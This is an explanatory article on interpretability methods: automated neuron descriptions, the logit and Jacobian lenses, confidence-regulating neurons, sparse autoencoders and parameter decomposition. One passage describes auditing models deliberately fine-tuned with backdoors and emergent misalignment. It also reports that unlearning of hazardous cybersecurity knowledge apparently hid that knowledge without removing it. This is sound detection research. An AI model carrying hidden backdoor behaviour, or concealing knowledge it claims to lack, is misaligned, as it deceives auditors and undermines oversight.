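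Nobody knows the correct description of a GPT-2 neuron, so an error might come from the describing model or from a neuron that no short description fits. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) separates these two causes by having language models describe artificial functions whose correct descriptions the researchers already know. The models generally captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. In the "stop" example, a model might miss that the word counts only after "don't" or "won't".

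### Different texts, different names

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly depend on which texts researchers search. If a neuron responds to both chess openings and contract clauses, researchers who search legal documents will name it differently from those who search a chess forum. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) reported cases like this in BERT, an early Google language model. A single neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. They recommended testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

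In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on the choice of text and on other details of the procedure. They scored about 250 sparse autoencoder features at a time, changed one detail, and scored them again. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 is perfect, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. These are their results for Apertus-8B, the larger of two models:

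| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random sample of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when a description was reworded, but drawing a new random sample from the same collection reordered the features almost completely. The measure of agreement between the two orderings can also be low when all the features have similar scores, so it may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is.

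Some of the variation between collections is probably genuine, since Wikipedia contains little computer code to activate a code feature. That can't explain why results differ between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than chance would predict. Scores averaged over many features varied much less, and in the smaller model the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections. A single test is therefore better evidence about a large set of descriptions than about any one of them.

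### Good scores from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same scoring to networks that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the random versions of small models scored relatively low.

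A network with random weights can have features with accurate descriptions because it still starts from the same vector each time a given word appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. One feature in an untrained network was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the descriptions' scores fell nearly to chance.

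The experiment shows that a good score is weak evidence that the model learned the concept during training. It doesn't show that the scoring is broken, because the descriptions of these features can be correct. Measuring the variety of tokens that activate each feature helps to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. In random networks, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues tested only autoencoder features, so it is unclear how individual neurons in a random network would score.

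Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. Descriptions of these features were right on 87% of test passages, compared with 90% for ordinary autoencoders. However, training could still change each direction substantially within that limit, and could freely change the part of the autoencoder that determines when a feature is active. When they fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

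### Tests that give away the answer

A scorer might do well without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. Passages that activated a feature averaged 1.9 marked tokens, and the others averaged 3.6. A rule that only compared a passage's number of marks with the number in inactive passages achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

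The original GPT-4 data has a related weakness. For 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, Chen used each passage's true average activation as the prediction for every token in it. These predictions scored 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. A real simulator doesn't have these averages, but the result shows that one could score fairly well by recognising which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them matter.

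The language models don't seem to have relied on the marks. When Chen redrew the marks so that their number carried no information, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, while the accuracy of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun changed by only 0.001. Chen does not conclude that published rankings of features are wrong, but recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

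Shuffling the descriptions is another useful check. Chen cut passages at random points from ordinary web text and scored 49 features with a newer model. The real descriptions scored only 0.331, but the shuffled ones scored 0.013, so nearly all of the 0.331 came from the descriptions.

### What a high score supports

If a description scores well on new passages and a shuffled one does not, researchers can reasonably use the description to predict when the component will be strongly active on similar text. To claim that the component responds only to the concept described, they also need good precision on near misses and on other kinds of text. They need to test weaker activations separately.

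A low score supports a much weaker conclusion. The neuron might be polysemantic, or it might represent a concept that people have no word for, as OpenAI points out. The describing model might also have missed a simple pattern, as happened in most attempts to describe the neuron that responds to "ab".

Even a perfect score would not show what the component does for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter or help to count sentences, and the same passages would activate it in either case.

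## Naming a component from its effect on the output

Two neurons that activate on the same full stops could still affect the rest of the model differently. An MLP neuron can only add or subtract a multiple of its fixed output vector, w, so researchers also try to name neurons by translating w into words.

### Projecting the output vector onto the vocabulary

The simplest translation treats w as if it were the final state of the residual stream. If U is the unembedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token, then

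token scores = U w

The highest-scoring tokens become the neuron's description. Researchers use this method, called the logit lens, on whole residual stream states as well as on single neurons. In *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to the method's variants, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into somewhat human-interpretable output, usually a distribution over tokens.

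For example, suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in U are (2, 0) for "John", (0, 2) for "Mary" and (−1, −1) for "store". A neuron with w = (1.5, 0.1) gets scores of 3.0, 0.2 and −1.6. At an activation of 2, it adds 6 to the logit of "John". At an activation of −2, it subtracts 6 from the logit of "John" and adds 3.2 to that of "store", the largest increase. The neuron therefore promotes the top-ranked tokens when its activation is positive and the bottom-ranked ones when it is negative.

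A list of top tokens is only informative if those tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / (average of (score − mean)²)²

Token scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is 98. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) report that neurons which encode a single coherent concept have high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that maximize kurtosis. This separates a mixed neuron into directions that they call vocabulary channels, without using any text or running the model. But a search for directions with sharply peaked token lists will miss anything the neuron does that such a list can't describe.

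The logit lens ignores whatever later layers do with w, and it assumes that the rescaling step before the unembedding stays the same whether or not the neuron is active. Either simplification can be wrong. For one group of neurons in the last layer, an analysis that holds the rescaling step fixed can miss much of the effect on the output.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

In the last layer of GPT-2 small, a few neurons have large output vectors that barely favour any token over another. This is odd because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should have shrunk these vectors if they did nothing useful. Katz and Belinkov, who noticed these neurons early on, speculated that they add a constant bias. Wes Gurnee and colleagues later found that raising these neurons' activations changed the entropy of the prediction more than raising other neurons' activations did, and named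 them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how a neuron can change the confidence of a prediction without favouring any token. They picked out candidates by comparing the length of w with a second number:

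LogitVar(w) = variance, across all tokens, of the cosine between w and the token's row of U

If a neuron adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax cancels it and the probabilities don't change. A low LogitVar means the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit. Six neurons in the last layer had both a low LogitVar and a long output vector.

Their effect comes from the final LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. Leaving out some learned constants, it computes

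LN(x) = (x − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the length of the vector. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and a neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4 that has no effect on the logits. The total length rises from 3 to √(9 + 16) = 5, so LayerNorm divides by a number 5/3 as large and every logit shrinks to 60% of its former value. If two tokens are competing and their logits differ by 2, the difference falls to 1.2. The same token still leads, but its probability falls from 88% to 77%. When the neuron is less active, the vector is shorter and the leading token's probability is higher.

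Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation using a version of the distinction between total and direct effects. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They did this once with LayerNorm working normally, to get the total effect, and once with its divisor frozen at the original value, to get the direct effect. In the example, removing the neuron with the divisor frozen at 5 doesn't change the logits, so the direct effect is zero. Removing it with the divisor free to change raises the probability back to 88%.

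The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the two effects differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

An entropy neuron's output vector can be long and still have little effect on the logits because it lies almost entirely in directions that U hardly amplifies. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions using singular value decomposition, which splits GPT-2's 768 dimensions into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly U amplifies each one when it produces the 50,257 scores. The amplification drops sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, leaving about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits, which they call an effective null space. In effect, training shifted a little of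 the model's capacity from representing tokens to controlling confidence.

The same pattern appeared in other model families, including Pythia, Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. In LLaMA 2, ablating certain neurons in the last layer changed the entropy of the prediction while rarely changing the most likely token. The evidence covers only final layers, which are followed by just LayerNorm and the unembedding.

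When a passage repeats an earlier sequence, a model can predict the continuation with great confidence, but its loss is high if the text then departs from the pattern. Stolfo and colleagues found that one use of entropy neurons is to hedge against this by making the model less confident in such passages. The lower confidence made predictions worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong.

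"Lowers confidence" is a short, accurate name, but neither the logit lens nor any other ranking of tokens would reveal it. RelP would also miss the effect because it treats the divisor as a constant. A low attribution score from such a method is therefore poor evidence that a last-layer neuron does nothing.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is:

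change in logit = c × log(frequency of the token)

If one token makes up 5% of all text and another 0.001%, their log frequencies differ by about 8.5. With c = 0.1, the common token gains about 0.85 on the rare one. Positive values of c push the prediction towards overall token frequencies, a sensible guess when the model has little else to go on, and negative values push it away. The study used Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so the true frequencies were available. The model's predictions tended to be closer to those frequencies when it was less certain, with a correlation of −0.63 between its entropy and a measure of the distance. The logit lens might return a list of common words for such a neuron, and a reader could easily conclude that the neuron is about those particular words.

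### Neurons that recur in retrained models

Gurnee and colleagues had found the entropy neurons while asking whether different training runs produce the same neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), they compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. Between 1% and 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other copies that consistently activated on the same text.

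Neurons can be sorted into families, partly by function. Some raise the scores of a particular set of tokens, and others lower them. Entropy neurons are another family. A further family effectively switches off attention heads by making them attend to the first token of the text, where there is nothing useful to copy. The logit lens suits the neurons that raise or lower the scores of sets of tokens. A neuron that switches off a head acts on the head's attention weights, and the tokens nearest to the neuron's output vector w may be unrelated to that effect.

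A neuron that reappears across models probably does something useful for language modelling, whether or not people have a word for it. The other 95% or more of neurons may also be useful, since two models could carry out the same function with differently arranged neurons.

### The Jacobian lens

For neurons before the last layer, the logit lens also doesn't account for how later layers change their contribution. Using the small vocabulary from before, suppose a neuron in an early layer has w = (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Mary" a score of 2 and "John" a score of 0. Now suppose that later layers move any amount in the second coordinate to the first. The neuron's final contribution is then (1, 0), which raises the score for "John" by 2 and leaves the score for "Mary" unchanged.

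The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for such changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final residual stream changes when someone nudges one coordinate at an earlier layer. For layer ℓ, the lens uses

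J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. The average runs over all positions t, over t itself and every later position t′ in the same text, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training data. Including later positions matters because a neuron can influence words well after the one that activated it. To read a residual stream vector h, one computes

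lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J_ℓ h))

with "norm" standing for the final normalisation. For a neuron's output vector, the ranking comes from U J_ℓ w in place of U w. In the example, J_ℓ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which turn (0, 1) into (1, 0) and give the right answer, "John".

Averaging over many prompts separates a vector's general meaning from how the model uses it in one prompt. In a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, nudging the residual stream towards "Texas" raises the score of "Austin", so slopes from that prompt alone could lead us to name the vector "Austin". Across a thousand varied prompts, a vector for Texas will more often make the model say "Texas". But averaging also cancels opposite effects. If a neuron raises a token's score by 2 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero.

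Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model's reply only counted to five. While it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which are in neither the prompt nor the reply, along with words related to introspection. In the last few layers, the lens instead showed the next token of the reply.

The lens has limits, most of which Gurnee and colleagues point out. They argue that only a small part of what a model represents can be put into words. The lens has one vector per token, so its basic form can't return a concept that takes several tokens to write. Its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also doesn't help with entropy neurons, because J_ℓ ends before the final normalisation and the lens still outputs a ranking of tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which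 Anthropic requested, is enthusiastic about the research but describes the lens as a useful, limited tool, for instance for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour during an audit.

Some positions in the text contribute very noisy slopes to the average. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced in October 2026, reduces their influence. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian J_c for each cluster c. One can write the ordinary lens as

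J = sum over clusters of (share of positions in c) × J_c

while the new lens uses

J++ = sum over clusters of (learned weight of c) × J_c

In practice, the learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the original. J++ also filters out spurious tokens and adopts a change from the R-lens, which computes the same kind of average with modified gradients. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of matched lenses for eight models, links that change to RelP.

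Ayonrinde and Lindsey found in their evaluations that the J++ lens identified the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They ask readers to treat their write-up like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

### What neurons add in Llama

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, used the J-lens to re-examine three common reasons for giving up on neurons. The reasons are that a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, that representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

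A good example is the "John" neuron, number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which activates on one prompt about a password cracker and another about a Gospel writer. When its gate reading is positive, its activation is always negative, so it adds −w, which promotes "John". Its effect on the output can therefore be given one short name, whereas a description based on the activating text would have to list two unrelated topics.

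A neuron would be much harder to interpret if −w pointed partly towards "John" and partly towards an unrelated word such as "tomato", because each activation would add both. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

This answers the first objection fairly well, but it does not mean that 99% of neurons have names. A neuron that regulates confidence adds no concept that a list of tokens could show, so it can't be counted as adding two. The result also depends on what counts as unrelated, and on a lens that is unreliable in early layers. There is a wider dispute about how many neurons people can name.

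Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether their meanings changed. If layers used entirely different coordinates, a vector that meant "John" in one layer would mean something else or nothing in another. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This finding can be reconciled with the logit lens's unreadable results in earlier layers, which were the reason for inventing the J-lens, if most layers share a set of coordinates that differs from the one the unembedding uses. That explanation would fit the change that Gurnee and colleagues saw in the last few layers, where words about the task gave way to the next token, but this doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

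The old observation held up for facts, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it along several readable paths. This is more hopeful than the result for the Dallas question, where the explanation left out 234 of the 257 traced neurons. Part of the difference may be that Arora and colleagues chose their 23 neurons using automatic descriptions of when neurons activate, the kind of description that failed to mention "John".

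### Detection, steering and auditing

If these readings are accurate, they should help people find neurons for a given purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this on several safety tasks in models with public weights. To choose neurons, they gave the top-activating passages, the automatic descriptions and the J-lens readings to a Claude agent or used a simple similarity search. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

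The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Since a description of w predicts what adding w will do, successful steering supports output-based names more directly than successful detection does.

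Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models hidden faults. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, in some cases from the weights alone. Fine-tuning tended to reuse functions that the neurons already had, which suggests that names from the original model are still of some use after fine-tuning.

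Another case study examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some seemed to work through a backdoor-like mechanism. A model's low score on a test of that knowledge would not show whether the knowledge had been hidden or removed.

These results support using neurons in practice, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from reading outputs. The selection also used activating passages, and one would expect a description of the input to matter most for a detector.

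### Where the two kinds of description disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They produced output-based descriptions by projecting a feature onto the vocabulary and by amplifying it and recording which tokens became more likely. When they steered models with the features, these descriptions matched the effects better than descriptions based on activating text. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results on tests of both inputs and outputs. They also used the output-based descriptions to find text that activated some features previously thought to be dead. Nobody had seen these features activate, so there were no top-activating passages from which to describe them.

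The disagreement affects what people mean when they call a neuron monosemantic, or having a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates several of researchers' criteria, including whether a unit activates on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For instance, the "John" neuron responds to an incoherent set of inputs but has the same effect each time.

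One can estimate from the weights how far the two descriptions of a neuron are likely to agree. If r is a vector with which the neuron reads the residual stream, the relevant number is

cosine = (r · w) / (length of r × length of w)

When the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights is near 1, the neuron adds more of what it detects, so "dog" would describe both its input and its output well. When the cosine is near −1, the neuron removes what it detects, so a description of the activating text gets the topic right but the effect backwards. When the cosine is near 0, the neuron detects one thing and adds another, so a description of its input doesn't reveal its output, or vice versa. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) applied this comparison to 12 models. Enrichment neurons, which add to what they detect, dominated in the early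 and middle layers, while later layers tended towards depletion neurons, which remove it. The paper proposes that enrichment neurons add detail to the model's representation of a concept as one of the first steps in recalling a fact. Descriptions of activating text are therefore most likely to mislead readers about a neuron's effect when the neuron is in a later layer.

The signs are easy to misread in a gated neuron because it has two reading vectors. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B adds a little more "again" when the stream already points toward that word, even though both reading vectors have a negative cosine with w, which would suggest that the neuron removes it.

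An output description also doesn't show when the neuron activates. The logit lens would correctly link the "again" neuron to that word, but w does not show that the neuron's strongest activations lower the word's score and usually come before other adverbs. If the neuron that activates on full stops does help to count sentences, its output may matter only through its effect on later neurons that use the count. A list of the tokens it promotes could then be as uninformative as a list of full stops, and naming the neuron would require tracing which later components depend on it.

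## Splitting a model into learned parts, and what is left unexplained

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and similar networks hoping to find parts of a language model that are easier to describe than its neurons. Many of the learned parts have clear descriptions, but all the parts together don't fully reproduce the original model. Even a convincing name for a part can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

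### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each learned feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions to rebuild the original vector. If x is a vector of activations, such as the residual stream at one position, then

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + d

Here f lists the activations of the features and has many more entries than x. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. A version called TopK keeps only the k largest entries, while JumpReLU keeps those above a learned threshold. Training adjusts E, D, b and d to minimise

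loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The penalty is often proportional to the sum of the activations in f. TopK doesn't need a penalty, since k already limits how many features can be active. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, includes an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which around 60 are active on an average token.

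The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from a few directions is to find the directions the model already uses.

A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Each feature reads a direction in the input and writes a direction in the output. A transcoder therefore replaces a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs, one feature can write to several layers.

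A transcoder can predict an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the transcoder's features hard to relate to the MLP's weights.

### The reconstruction error

The part of x that an autoencoder fails to rebuild is

error = x − x̂

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted linear functions of x to predict the error and tested them on held-out vectors.

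The size of the error was very predictable, with a linear function explaining between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger autoencoders also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The full error vector, which includes direction, was harder to predict. A linear function explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, depending on the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

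In the middle layers, giving an autoencoder more features while keeping the number of active ones fixed reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. For example, if a small autoencoder left 20% of the variance unexplained, half from linear error and half from nonlinear error, a larger one might cut the linear error from 10% to 5%, but the nonlinear error would stay at about 10%. If this trend continues, making this kind of autoencoder larger will not be enough to eliminate the error. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly, though there were fewer autoencoders to compare.

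A better encoder didn't help much. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions and searched for a better combination of them for each vector, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences only weakly support the idea that nonlinear error contains something other than features not yet learned.

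The model uses the information in the error. When Engels and colleagues replaced x with x̂, the model's predictions got worse, and adding back either part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. The loss can be large. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder made the model predict text only about as well as it had after 10% of its training.

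### An important node with no description

Researchers who trace circuits through autoencoder features can't drop the error, because they would then be studying a different and worse model. They write each activation x as x̂ + error, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and pass both terms on to later layers. The error becomes a node in the circuit, and ablating it can change the model's answer.

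The usual ways of naming a component don't work on the error node. A feature has a fixed direction and an activation that varies, so one can collect the texts on which it is most active. The error is the vector left over at one position, and its direction changes at the next token. Projecting it onto the vocabulary might produce a list of words, but the list would apply only to that position in that text. Earlier components also explain little of the error. Engels and colleagues could predict at most about 10% of the total error from the autoencoder outputs of the components just before it.

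### Splitting and absorption

Even features that rebuild the activations well can have misleading names, partly because features often form hierarchies. In a larger autoencoder, a feature for mathematics may split into separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. Such splitting is fairly harmless, since both features have accurate names, but it means that the number of features depends partly on the chosen size of the autoencoder.

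Absorption is more of a problem. Suppose one direction of length 1 represents "starts with S", a perpendicular direction of length 1 represents the word "short", and the model's vector for "short" is their sum. With a separate feature for each direction, both must be active, and the sum of activations, which training penalises, is 1 + 1 = 2. But if the "short" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours an "S" feature that is inactive on "short".

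Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but not when one of them occurred only together with another. They then found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6,510 of one autoencoder tracked words starting with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but was inactive on "short". Feature 1,085, which tracked the word "short", was active instead. Its direction aligned with "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as feature 6,510's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount to "starts with S".

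Ablating feature 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "S" direction from the feature beforehand, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The obvious name for each feature is therefore wrong. "Starts with S" omits feature 6,510's exception for "short", and "the word short" leaves out the spelling information that the model was using from feature 1,085. Reading the passages that activate feature 6,510 would not reveal the exception, because "short" isn't among them.

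Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. They measured it only for first letters, and in Gemma 2 2B only up to layer 17, but the argument applies wherever one feature implies another.

### Features that are almost always active

Some autoencoder features, called dense features, are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. It is hard to see what the passages that activate them have in common. Some researchers suspected that these features were accidents of training and added penalties to get rid of them.

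In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features reflect something in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They took one autoencoder, deleted the directions of all its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense features do reflect something in the model's activations.

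Most of the densest features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Activations in an autoencoder can't be negative, so it needs two features for a quantity that varies both ways, much as a neuron has two poles. Sun and colleagues worked out what several groups of dense features track:

| Group | What the features track |
|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
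| Context | which of a passage's main ideas is current |
| Confidence | how uncertain the next prediction is |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful words | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |

The confidence group resembles the last-layer neurons that regulate confidence. Its features lie partly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. When Sun and colleagues ablated one pair of these features, the entropy of the predictions changed, but it changed much less when they froze the final rescaling step.

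The context group is the strangest, because no single name seems to fit its features in every passage. In one passage, a feature followed facts about a casino while its opposite followed the search for a buyer. In another, the same two features followed healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a second language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The second model couldn't tell in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages. The features may track whatever the text is about, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

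They explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparser ones. The experiments are good evidence against discarding dense features, but they don't show that each one has its own function.

### Different features from the same model

If autoencoders found the model's own features, training one twice should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors.

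In Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

On average, the unshared features were harder to describe, but some had excellent descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. The closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. Any single autoencoder therefore probably misses many features that people could easily name.

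The 30% overlap depends on the settings. Longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an older design, which penalises the sum of activations, agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of small autoencoders for GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement. But the overlap shrank as the number of features grew, which is evidence against the idea that larger autoencoders will reveal a definitive list. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

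### Decomposing the weights

Another option is to split the weights themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding pieces that add up to the model's original weights, with as few as possible necessary on any one input and each as simple as possible.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues published the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each piece was a complete set of weights, as large as the model, so a thousand pieces needed as much memory as a thousand copies of the model. On every input, the method used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered most, ran the model with only those, and penalised any change in the output. The method depends on these estimates, which can be wrong.

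The stochastic version uses much smaller pieces. Each one belongs to a single weight matrix and consists of two vectors, U and V. Given an input x, it produces

output of the piece = (V · x) × U

Each piece reads one direction and writes another, like a neuron without the nonlinear function. A second network replaces the gradient estimates and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. To check the predictions, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from zero to full strength.

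Scaling the unimportant pieces by random strengths is a stricter test than deleting them all at once. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant. Deleting only one shifts the logit by 3, which shows that the model uses both.

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire or did the work through the MATS research programme, published the third version, VPD, in May 2026. Random strengths rarely hit on the most damaging combination, so VPD also searches for it with gradients. It minimises

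loss = β₁ × output change at the worst strengths found + β₂ × output change at random strengths + β₃ × total importance + β₄ × extra charge for pieces that are often important + β₅ × size of the leftover weights

The researchers choose the constants β. The fourth term discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. The leftover weights are the original matrices minus the sum of the pieces, so including them makes the total exact. The method always counts them as unimportant.

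### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 were important at any one token. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of pieces allowed by a factor of eight, and the number of live pieces stayed about the same, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features they got. This is fairly strong evidence that VPD avoids splitting. The narrow copies that a transcoder can add would ruin the output in VPD, because VPD's test would keep turning them on in the wrong places.

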